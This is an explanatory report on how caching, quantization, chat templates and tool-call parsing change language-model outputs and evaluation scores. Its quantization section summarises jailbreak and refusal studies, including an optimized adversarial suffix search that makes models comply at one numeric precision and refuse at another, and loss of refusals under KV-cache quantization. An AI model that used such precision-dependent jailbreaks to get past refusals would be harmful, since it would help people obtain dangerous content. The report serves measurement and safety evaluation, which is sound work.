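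In llama.cpp, switching caching on changed 36.2% of the episodes for Qwen2.5-7B at 16 bits and 75.0% with weights stored at 4 bits. An episode counted as changed if even one token differed, so many of these episodes may have ended the same way. These figures come from one fixed order of tasks, but ten random orders gave similar averages of 37.4% and 82.5%. In vLLM, switching caching on changed 62.5% of episodes at 16 bits.

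Near-ties again explain which tokens flipped. In the 4-bit model, caching flipped 19 of the 42 tokens that had led the next-best token by less than 0.1 in score, but only 4 of the nearly 8,700 that had led by more than 1.

Near-ties were about equally common at 16 and 4 bits, but caching changed the scores much more at 4 bits. Patodiya traced most of the increase to the arithmetic that llama.cpp uses for 4-bit weights. Converting the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit file and running them with the 16-bit kernels reduced the share of changed episodes from 81.9% to 33.4%. Other engines may therefore show a different pattern.

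Agent episodes are more likely to change than answers to single questions. On GSM8K at 16 bits, caching changed the text of only 3.5% of answers. If each of ten requests in an episode had an independent 3.5% chance of changing, about 30% of episodes would change ($1-0.965^{10}$), which is not far from the measured 37.4%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it shows how rare changes to individual requests can add up over an episode.

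The contents of the cache also affected whether repeating a cached run gave the same results. llama.cpp keeps a second store of earlier conversations by default. Repeating a cached run of the 4-bit model changed 31 of the 80 episodes with this store on, but only one with it off. In vLLM, starting a fresh server before each run removed the differences. A researcher with a private server can take these steps, but a customer of a shared endpoint can't control what other users leave in its cache.

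### Why average accuracy may hardly move

Changed text often leads to the same final answer, and the changes that do affect correctness can cancel out. Suppose that $b$ of $n$ questions are right only with caching and $c$ are right only without it. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{share of questions affected}=\frac{b+c}{n}.$$

Inference software can change the text of many answers while barely changing the score. In Patodiya's test of the 4-bit model on 500 GSM8K problems, caching changed the text of 227 answers (45.4%) but the correctness of only 12. Nine became right and three became wrong, so the score rose from 453 to 459, a difference that chance could easily produce.

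Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, found a similar pattern with a 14-billion-parameter model on 200 science questions. Recomputing the model's stored numbers (the KV cache) halfway through an answer changed the rest of the text in 166 cases and changed whether the answer was correct in 20. Eleven of those 20 changes went in one direction and nine in the other, so accuracy differed by one percentage point. With 32-bit arithmetic, recomputing changed none of the texts.

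If every change in correctness is equally likely to help or hurt, the typical difference in accuracy is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$, where $b+c$ is the number of questions whose correctness changes and $n$ is the total number of questions. Twenty changes among 200 questions give a typical difference of 2.2 percentage points, while ten changes among the 30 AIME problems give 10.5 points. Scores on a small test can therefore differ widely even if neither set-up is better.

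The changes may not always cancel out. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, also compared runs with and without caching. According to Patodiya, they found that accuracy shifted in one direction under most of their conditions. Patodiya's experiments, which used other models and questions, did not reproduce this shift. Even when the average is stable, single transcripts can change, which matters to a researcher studying, for example, one in which an agent broke a rule.

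Averaging over many sampled answers reduces numerical drift. Yuan and colleagues measured the DeepSeek model's AIME accuracy on six set-ups at a temperature of 0.7. The standard deviation across set-ups was 1.7 points when they averaged over 16 answers per problem and 0.4 points when they averaged over 64. Pape and colleagues repeated their GSM8K test at the same temperature, and the gaps between engines, which came largely from default settings, stayed almost the same.

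### The cost of repeatable answers

Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers by using *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size. These kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the amount of work. In the lab's own speed test, 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

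SGLang has offered a deterministic mode since September 2025. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut tokens produced per second by up to 74%. In one *LLM-42* (2026) experiment, a single request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and reduced its speed by 56%. A commercial host therefore has a strong reason to leave such a mode off.

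Zhao and colleagues propose a faster method, which keeps most of the ordinary kernels and controls the batch size instead. Their system processes each prompt alone, then fills every batch up to the same size while the model generates the answers. It produced 15 to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels. It guarantees the same results only if the hardware, software versions, number format and division of the model between GPUs stay the same. Batch-invariant kernels can also give different results on different types of GPU, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

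32-bit arithmetic makes results more stable across hardware, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice the memory and time of bfloat16. For a small experiment on a private machine, sending one request at a time with prefix caching off may be enough. Patodiya got exact repeats this way with ordinary kernels, but requests took an average of 0.87 seconds instead of 0.29.

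## What does quantization change?

Quantization to 8 bits usually reduces accuracy only slightly, and with good methods the loss is only slightly larger at 4 bits. The effect on safety behaviour is harder to predict. In controlled tests, some models refused harmful requests less often after 4-bit quantization, others refused more often, and many showed no clear change.

### How rounding to 4 bits works

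A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. In a simple symmetric scheme, the software divides the weights into small groups and picks a scale $s$ for each group, so that the largest absolute value becomes 7. It stores each weight $x$ as a whole number $q$ and later multiplies by the scale to get an approximate weight $\hat{x}$:

$$s=\frac{\max|x|}{7},\qquad q=\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{s}\right),\qquad \hat{x}=s\,q.$$

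For example, a group with the weights 0.12, −0.53, 0.91 and 0.07 has a scale of 0.91/7 = 0.13. Dividing each weight by the scale gives about 0.92, −4.08, 7 and 0.54, which round to 1, −4, 7 and 1. Multiplying these by the scale gives the weights the model uses, which are 0.13, −0.52, 0.91 and 0.13. The first three have barely changed, but the smallest has nearly doubled.

One very large weight can make the other weights in its group less accurate. If the third weight were 9.1, the scale would be 1.3 and the other three weights would all become zero. Smaller groups limit this error to fewer weights but need more scales, which is why a "4-bit" file often takes up 4.25 to 5 bits per weight.

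With 8-bit integers (INT8), the formula divides by 127 instead of 7, so the steps are much smaller. Floating-point formats such as FP8 and FP4 space their values unevenly, with smaller steps near zero. FP4 can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. The table shows the same four weights in three formats, with the FP4 scale chosen so that the largest weight becomes 6.

| Original | INT8 | INT4 | FP4 |
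|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.122 | 0.13 | 0.152 |
| −0.53 | −0.530 | −0.52 | −0.455 |
| 0.91 | 0.910 | 0.91 | 0.910 |
| 0.07 | 0.072 | 0.13 | 0.076 |

FP4 preserves the smallest weight better than INT4 but distorts the −0.53 weight more. Two common methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to reduce the harm from rounding. GPTQ compensates for rounding errors by adjusting the weights it hasn't rounded yet, and AWQ rescales weights before rounding them. Two 4-bit files of the same model can therefore contain quite different errors.

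### Why two "FP8" hosts may differ

Besides the weights, a host can quantize the *activations*, the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each input. The engine has to round them while it runs, and a few can be 100 times larger than the average, which causes the same problem as the weight of 9.1. A host can also quantize the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and takes up much of the memory in long conversations. One "FP8" host may quantize only the weights, while another also quantizes the activations and the cache.

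FP8 has two common versions. E4M3 uses three bits for the fraction and E5M2 uses two, so between 1 and 2, E4M3 values are 0.125 apart and E5M2 values are 0.25 apart. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, compared the two in vLLM by sending 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B. The weights stayed at 16 bits and only the KV cache format changed. The model refused 99 requests with a 16-bit cache, 93 with E4M3 and 69 with E5M2.

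Hosts may also use one scale for a whole matrix or separate scales for parts of it, and may leave sensitive layers at 16 bits. Even hosts with identical settings can run different kernels. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) describes a vLLM configuration for FP8 caches that uses one kernel if the server can reach an NVIDIA download site and silently switches to another if it can't.

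### Models that developers release at 4 bits

Using 4-bit weights is not always a downgrade, because some developers release their models that way. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights in MXFP4, an FP4 format in which each group of 32 weights shares a scale, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking with most of its weights in INT4. Both developers included the rounding in the last stage of training so the models could adapt to it.

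The original weights of these models are 4-bit. A 16-bit copy contains the same rounded values in a larger format and can't restore lost detail. The score differences between hosts of gpt-oss-120b therefore don't show that the low-scoring hosts had reduced the weights to 4 bits. But a host that converts the original weights to a different 4-bit format adds new errors.

### Effects on capability

*Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2025) reports over 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The FP8 and INT8 versions used 8 bits for both weights and activations, while the INT4 version quantized only the weights. The paper also covers reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek R1. The table shows some of the scores.

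| Model and test | 16-bit | FP8 | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.8 | 82.0 | 84.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 30.8 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming (HumanEval) | 67.3 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, long documents (RULER) | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, hard mathematics (MATH level 5) | 38.9 | 38.8 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
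| R1 Distill Llama 70B, AIME 2024 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 30.1 | 29.8 | 26.7 | 24.6 |

With FP8, every model kept at least 99% of its average score on the academic and reasoning tests. With INT4, every model kept at least 96%, except the smallest reasoning model, which kept 93.5%. That model dropped 5.5 points on AIME, which has too few problems for the result to be conclusive by itself, but it also lost about two points on each of the other two reasoning tests.

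These results come from carefully tuned versions, and a host may use worse ones. An earlier study had found that the 405B model scored 10 points lower with INT8 than with FP8 on a set of hard tests, but Kurtić and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.7 points with a better procedure. The method also matters at 4 bits, where the 8B model scored 67.1 on HumanEval with GPTQ and 63.0 with AWQ.

Quantization can do much more damage below 4 bits. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) found that 2-bit models often produced much longer reasoning, repeated themselves in loops or ran out of tokens before finishing.

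Quantizing the cache can also do more harm than quantizing the weights to the same number of bits. Xu and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5-7B followed precise formatting instructions. Its score fell from 69.5% with a 16-bit cache to 59.9% at 8 bits and 16.8% at 6 bits.

### Effects on refusals and jailbreaks

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compares three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. In one test, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts. In the other, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the models continue. The table shows how much the share of compliant replies changed at 4 bits, in percentage points.

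| Model | Jailbreak prompts | Reply already started |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | −1.6 |

Only the changes of −10.3 and +6.2 points were statistically significant, and they have opposite signs. A researcher who ran only one of the tests would have missed at least one of these changes. The size of the Qwen2.5-3B effect is uncertain because an AI judge labelled the replies. Kaya's labels for a sample of them gave an estimate of +19.4 points, with a wide margin of error.

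The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the model's drop doesn't mean that quantization made it better at recognizing harm. Kaya hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. If $W$ is the original weights and $E$ is the rounding error, the 4-bit model is $W+E$. Kaya built models with weights

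$$W+aE,\qquad a=-1,\ \tfrac12,\ 1,\ 2,$$

so that $a=-1$ reverses the error and $a=2$ doubles it. Compliance changed roughly in proportion to $a$, by −7.2 points per unit for Llama-3.2-3B and +4.6 for Qwen2.5-3B. Six random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero on each model.

The direction of the change therefore depended on the particular rounding error, which depends on the quantization method. AWQ reproduced the change in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for llama.cpp, changed neither significantly. MXFP4 lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts by 16 points but left Qwen2.5-3B's rate on started replies almost unchanged. The effects of the random errors also varied, from −7.3 to +6.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B, so six of them give only a rough estimate of the range of effects chance can produce.

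This helps explain why other studies disagree. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and collected about 322,000 responses. At 4 bits with AWQ, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. It rose from 18.5% to 36.0% for SmolLM3-3B, which was already the weakest model at 16 bits.

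*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports far larger losses. It covered 51 combinations of model and format, using models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points even though an automatic measure of text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ. With the llama.cpp formats Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M, Q6_K and Q8_0, refusals as labelled by an AI judge never changed by more than three points.

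The most extreme of these results need some caution. The AWQ version of Llama-3.2-1B refused 62 points less often, but its text-quality score also rose by eight points, which rounding alone would not normally cause. The AWQ and GPTQ versions may have differed from the baseline in some other way. They also normally run on different engines from llama.cpp files, so the engine could explain part of the difference between formats.

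Human raters found no clear change in one model's safety at 4 bits, but a clear loss at 2 bits. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists rated Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 1,067 risky questions. They judged 7.4% of answers unsafe at 16 bits, 7.8% with a 4-bit method called QUIK and 13.5% with a 2-bit method called QuIP#. At 2 bits, another 6.3% of answers were gibberish or repetition, up from 0.7%.

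QUIK's effect on safety varied by model, however. When an AI judge scored answers to the same questions, QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral-7B, whose share of safe answers fell from 84.8% to 76.4%. Researchers therefore can't assume that a method that preserved one model's refusals will preserve another's.

### Refusals with a quantized cache

Xu and colleagues tested simulated cache quantization on eleven models and found no number of bits that was safe for all of them. They measured

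$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\text{requests refused at 16 bits but not at }b\text{ bits}}{\text{requests refused at 16 bits}}.$$

With a 4-bit cache, the flip rate on a set of 520 harmful requests was 90.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, 15.2% for Mistral-7B and 0.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-2-9B kept almost all its refusals at 3 bits but lost 91.8% of them at 2 bits.

The flip rate doesn't count requests that a model newly refuses, so a positive rate doesn't prove that the model refuses less overall. On another set of 320 requests, Qwen2.5-72B had a flip rate of 1.4% with a 4-bit cache, but its refusals rose from 214 to 222.

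Qwen2.5-7B also became much worse at predicting text and following instructions, so its collapse was not specific to safety. Some of its failures to refuse may have been useless to an attacker. Mistral-7B is more worrying for someone who checks only text quality, because it lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%.

Most of the damage came from rounding the keys, which contain very large values in certain positions. Keeping the cache of the first two layers at 16 bits reduced Qwen2.5-7B's flip rate from 90.3% to 1.9%. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* cites a separate project, Easy-Kuant, which found the same collapse in the Qwen2.5 family with FP8 and FP4 caches in vLLM and also traced it to the keys.

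Rounding activations can weaken refusals too. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* tested seven ways of approximating activations, including quantization, and found that they consistently reduced safety across ten models.

### Effects on bias and truthfulness

Quantization also shifts measures of social bias in both directions. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that 17.8% of the changes in bias scores were statistically significant, or 11.4% after correcting for the large number of tests. The significant changes were centred on zero, so quantization did not make models systematically more or less biased.

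*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a more negative conclusion about fairness, but its individual results are also mixed. One of its measures is the gap between two groups in how often the model predicts a favourable outcome. For a Llama model, the gap was 6.1 at 16 bits, 13.8 with 8-bit GPTQ and 0.2 with 4-bit GPTQ. The smaller gap at 4 bits is still a change in behaviour, although on this measure the 4-bit model was closer to the original than the 8-bit model was.

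How truthfully a quantized model answers depends a good deal on the prompt. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) tested models quantized to 4 to 2 bits, using 15 rewordings of honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. The models' answers stayed stable under honest and neutral instructions, but deceptive instructions easily led them to give false answers. A truthfulness test with only neutral prompts could miss this weakness.

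### Changes on single prompts

As with prefix caching, many answers can change while the average stays stable. When Kaya wrote the start of Llama-3.2-3B's replies, the rate of harmful answers was the same at 4 bits as at 16. But the judge's label changed for 104 of the 562 prompts (18.5%), with equal numbers becoming harmful and harmless. Even at 8 bits, labels changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model, though the rates of harmful answers did not change significantly. One changed answer is therefore poor evidence that quantization has weakened a model's safety training.

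In the bias study, too, 13% to 21% of responses flipped on tests where the overall score did not change significantly. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* that quantizing weights to 3 or 4 bits harms certain inputs disproportionately.

Switching between two 16-bit formats can also change a model's output. FP16 keeps three more binary digits than bfloat16 but covers a narrower range. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that 64% to 70% of programming prompts produced different text in the two formats at temperature zero.

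Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, searched for prompts on which such a difference decides whether a model refuses. They added a string of tokens to each of 50 harmful requests and repeatedly changed it to minimize

$$L_{\text{FP16}}(\text{compliant reply})+L_{\text{bfloat16}}(\text{refusal}),$$

where $L$ is low if the model is likely to produce the reply in brackets. The search therefore favours strings that make the model comply in FP16 and refuse in bfloat16. It succeeded for 84.0% of requests on average across four models, from 68% for Llama-2-7B to 96% for Mistral-7B. Between 16-bit and 8-bit integers, it succeeded for 99.5%.

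These figures don't measure how often ordinary prompts behave this way. With a budget of 200 steps, random search found such a string for only 2% of requests on Vicuna-7B and none on Llama-2-7B, while the optimized search found one for 72% and 68%. Wang and colleagues also judged only the first sentence of each reply, so a reply counted as a success may open compliantly but contain little harmful content after that.

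Bfloat16 can also be the less safe format. When Wang and colleagues reversed the search, they found jailbreak strings that worked in bfloat16 but not in FP16 for 52% to 72% of requests. Saved strings may therefore be a poor way to compare two hosts, because an attack optimized at one host's precision could fail at the other's even if a fresh attack would work equally well on both.

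## What goes wrong when the chat template is wrong?

A wrong chat template can make a model continue a user's question instead of answering it, or lose the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The request still succeeds and the reply is usually fluent, so a researcher can easily mistake the fault for a trait of the model. The effects can be large. MiniMax (2025) reports that its open-weight model M2 scored 87 on a test of tool use with access to its earlier reasoning and 64 without it.

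### From messages to a string

Suppose a script sends a model the system message "Answer in French" and the user message "What is the capital of Spain?" The table shows, from top to bottom, the string that a correct template would produce and the string from an invented template with three faults, with the control markers described in words.

| Correct template | Faulty template |
|---|---|
| start-of-text marker | start-of-text marker, twice |
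| marker that opens the system message | marker that opens the user's turn |
| Answer in French | Answer in French |
| end-of-message marker | – |
| marker that opens the user's turn | – |
| What is the capital of Spain? | What is the capital of Spain? |
| end-of-message marker | end-of-message marker |
| marker that opens the assistant's turn | – |

Both strings contain all the words of both messages, so the second string's faults are easy to overlook. It makes the system message part of the user's question and doesn't show that the assistant's turn comes next.

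Small departures matter because of how developers train chat models. A developer starts with a base model, which can only continue text, and trains it further on conversations in one fixed format. If $m$ is the list of messages, $T$ the template and $y$ the desired reply, this training lowers

$$-\log p\,(y \mid T(m)).$$

The formula includes only strings produced by $T$, so training doesn't directly determine how the model responds to $T'(m)$, the same messages formatted with another template. The model may still work well with a similar template, but this isn't guaranteed.

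### The Harmony format of gpt-oss

OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on an unusually elaborate format called Harmony. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes five roles, in descending order of authority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The assistant's messages also have channels. Reasoning goes in "analysis", calls to the developer's functions in "commentary" and the answer for the user in "final".

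In the card's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The string begins with a system message that gives the model's identity, the date, the reasoning level and the list of channels. The developer message that follows contains an instruction to be friendly and the definition of a weather tool. The user's question and the opening of the assistant's turn come next. The model then writes one line of reasoning in the analysis channel and a tool call in the commentary channel.

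In the documentation of its Harmony code, OpenAI warns that gpt-oss won't work correctly without this format, but adds that customers of a host needn't worry about it. That was too optimistic, because the template published with the weights had faults of its own. In August 2025, users listed several in a thread on Hugging Face titled *Errors in chat template compared to spec*:

- The template put any text before a tool call into the analysis channel. If the model had told the user its plan, the plan came back to it as private reasoning.
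- It kept old reasoning before tool calls even after the model had finished its answer.
- It wrote the plain word "json" in tool calls where the model itself writes a control marker first.
- A settings file didn't list the marker that ends a tool call as a stopping point, so the model kept writing after the call.

Another supposed fault in the template was a mistake in OpenAI's guide. The model ends its final answer with a special marker, and the guide showed this marker in the history of later turns. The template used the ordinary end-of-message marker instead. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the template was right and promised to correct the guide.

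### Common faults

Hugging Face advises researchers to turn off the tokenizer's own markers when they tokenize text that a template has already formatted, because the tokenizer can add a second start marker. If the template contains no start marker, the same setting would leave the text without one. In the engine comparison by Pape and colleagues, an extra start marker lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics by about eight points.

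A template can also drop a system message or merge it into the user's turn. In Harmony, merging the developer's instructions into the user's turn would lower them from the second rank of authority to the third. An experiment on whether the model obeys the developer over the user would then give a misleading result. Published cases of a host doing this seem to be rare. In a related case from the gpt-oss thread, a user passed the name of a built-in tool as a string instead of a list, and the template wrote a heading for tools with nothing under it, without raising an error.

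Some templates insert text that nobody requested. When the same user rendered a conversation with one developer instruction, the string began with statements that the model was ChatGPT, that its knowledge ended in June 2024 and that the date was 10 August 2025. These lines are part of the format, and OpenAI's own example includes them. A researcher who asks gpt-oss its name may therefore get back the name in the template, and a script run on different days sends different prompts because the date changes.

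Hugging Face explains that a model may extend the user's message instead of replying if the prompt lacks a marker for the assistant's turn. Some models don't need this marker, but leaving it out can cause serious problems with others. Its absence contributed to Kimi K2's failed tool calls on vLLM.

Templates often also control how much a model reasons. For gpt-oss, one line in the system message sets the reasoning level. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% on AIME 2025 at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. The model also scored 80.0% on Azure in August 2025, when Azure's server ignored this setting.

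Switching reasoning off may not work. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b still reasoned in all 1,000 responses with the effort set to "none", which isn't one of the three levels OpenAI trained. The researchers' program separated reasoning from answers only if they had asked for reasoning, so it scored both together and couldn't find an answer in 95 responses to logic questions.

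The reasoning mode can also affect other settings. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the company's API turns reasoning on by default and then ignores any temperature a researcher sets, including zero, without raising an error.

### Earlier reasoning in long conversations

When a conversation has several turns, software must either keep the model's earlier reasoning or remove it. Suppose an agent has read the history $H_t$. It writes some reasoning $r_t$ and an action $a_t$, and a tool returns the result $o_t$. With $\oplus$ for "followed by", *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes two possible histories for the next step, which in simplified form are

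$$H_{t+1}=H_t\oplus r_t\oplus a_t\oplus o_t \qquad\text{or}\qquad H_{t+1}=H_t\oplus a_t\oplus o_t.$$

The second history includes the model's actions but not the reasoning behind them, so the model has to work out its plan again at every step. MiniMax tested M2 with both histories.

| Test | Reasoning kept | Reasoning removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
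| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The difference on τ²-Bench is about as large as the one between DeepSeek's own endpoint and the worst of 32 hosts in Moustafa's comparison, although the models and the selection of tasks differ. The difference on SWE-bench Verified could be chance, because the test has 500 problems and the standard error of a difference between two single runs is therefore roughly three points. MiniMax doesn't report how many runs it made.

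Much of the loss happens in the customer's software. MiniMax explains that OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions format doesn't support sending reasoning back to the model, and that many applications omit it even when they use a format that does. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* attributes much of the feedback about M2's performance gaps to users accidentally discarding the reasoning.

The rule is different for gpt-oss. OpenAI says that software should remove the reasoning from past assistant turns. But the model needs the reasoning behind its latest tool call while it is still working through a series of them. The published template kept old reasoning too long, while vLLM used to discard reasoning that the model needed, according to an automated reply in the forum thread *can we preserve reasoning state across turns for multi-turn conversations for gpt-oss*. The reply adds that vLLM has since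 fixed this.

DeepSeek's API returned an error if a request to the older deepseek-reasoner model included reasoning from earlier turns. But with DeepSeek V4, the API returns an error if a request with tools omits that reasoning. If the earlier turns involved no tool calls, the API ignores any reasoning it receives from them.

A newer kind of error occurs when a program sends back a tool call without its reasoning, as happened to a LangChain user in *Missing `reasoning_content` field*. Claude models also require the reasoning with tool results, and LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* warns that clients built for OpenAI's format don't fully support this. These errors stop an experiment before it can record a misleading score.

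Rules can also differ within a model family. Kimi's *use thinking models* tells customers to return every earlier message from Kimi K3.1 Pro in full, including its reasoning. An older version of Kimi's guide gave a similar instruction for K2 Thinking. But in July 2026, Kimi's *Model differences* listed "not kept" as the default for another of the company's models.

People who share copies of a model sometimes change whether its chat template keeps earlier reasoning. voves, in *[FIX] VLLM reasoning with mm*, proposed a template for a quantized copy of MiniMax-M3 that strips out earlier reasoning to save space. A researcher who used that template could blame quantization for a drop in the agent's performance that the missing reasoning caused.

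### Effects on refusals

Templates can change how often a model refuses harmful requests, but the clearest recent evidence concerns the template used in training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The researchers trained one version of each student on harmless instructions with the usual chat markers and another on the same instructions as plain text. They then tested every model with its standard chat template. The table shows attack success rates on harmful requests.

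| Student and test | Before distillation | Trained on plain text | Trained with chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

These are the most striking cases, but training with chat markers gave a higher rate than training on plain text for all three students on all four tests. One plausible explanation is that refusals are partly tied to the chat format, so harmless training in that format disturbs them more than the same training in plain text.

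In a follow-up by Budathoki and colleagues, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench showed a large increase only when both the student and the teacher saw chat markers. The rate was 51.4% when both saw them, 18.3% when only the student did and 16.9% when only the teacher did. These results cast doubt on their conclusion that the student's template matters most.

Every test in the experiment used the correct template, so the results don't show what a host's faulty template would do. A direct test would send the same harmful requests to the same weights under a correct and a faulty template. Reasoning models might show an effect. OpenAI trained gpt-oss, for example, to refuse through deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers, so a template that suppresses reasoning could weaken refusals.

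Some safety tests may suppress reasoning by accident. Researchers sometimes write the first words of a compliant reply and let the model continue, as Kaya did with quantized models. Hugging Face's software closes the reasoning block before a reply started this way, so a reasoning model continues the reply without reasoning first. A higher compliance rate could then come from the compliant opening or from the lack of reasoning. Putting the opening text in the reasoning field instead leaves the block open.

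### Telling a template fault from a trait

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces these complaints to a 26 March change in how the software handled earlier reasoning. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once if a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing reasoning on every later turn and left only the latest block, so Claude continued to edit code without its reasons for the earlier edits.

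The bug had the same effect as a chat template that strips out reasoning, although it wasn't in a template. It got past code reviews and automated tests, partly because it appeared only in resumed sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. The bug didn't affect the API, so a researcher who tested the same models there would not have noticed any forgetfulness.

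Repeating the run doesn't expose a faulty chat template, and trying a second host may not either, since both may load the same template from the model's files. The researcher's log usually contains the original messages, not the string the model received.

A more reliable check is to render the same conversation with the developer's reference code and with the template under test, then find the first token that differs. Comparing token IDs is better than comparing text because the tokenizer can add a second start marker after the template is applied. The conversation should include a system message, a tool call and a later question, because several of the gpt-oss faults appeared only in conversations with tool calls. If an endpoint doesn't return its tokens, an unexpected prompt length can still indicate inserted or missing text.

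If two serving stacks turn the same conversation into the same token sequence, the chat template isn't causing the difference in their results. In *Using InternVL3 to perform OCR tasks yields worse results in vLLM*, a user reported that the model read text in images much less accurately on vLLM than on LMDeploy. An automated reply attributed this to an old error in the published template, but the user already had the corrected version, so the cause was probably elsewhere in the stack.

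## Why do tool calls fail on some hosts and not on others?

A model only writes text, so for a tool call to work, the host's software must describe the tools to the model correctly and then find the call in the model's answer. Hosts differ in how well they do this. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tested endpoints for the company's open-weight model Kimi K2 0905 on 15 November 2025 and found that the share of valid tool calls ranged from 72% to 100%. Some test programs also record a failed call as if the model had chosen not to act.

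### Two conversions outside the weights

A script offers a tool by sending the server its name, a description and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) explains that the model never receives this information directly. The server uses the chat template to write the tools into the prompt and, after the model responds, uses the tool-call parser to turn the model's text into a structured call.

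Suppose a script offers Kimi K2 a search tool. The table shows two calls the model might write, with words in place of the control markers.

| Part of the call | Call the parser finds | Call the parser misses |
|---|---|---|
| Start | marker that opens a tool call | marker that opens a tool call |
| Identifier | functions.search:2 | search:2 |
| Separator | marker that opens the arguments | marker that opens the arguments |
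| Arguments | {"queries": ["weather in Paris"]} | {"queries": ["weather in Paris"]} |
| End | marker that closes the tool call | marker that closes the tool call |

According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the engine's parser for this model found the tool's name by splitting the identifier at the full stop and taking the second part, up to the colon. For the first call, this gives "search". The second call's identifier has no full stop and therefore no second part, so the code raised an error and discarded the whole call, even though the tool and the arguments are obvious to a human reader.

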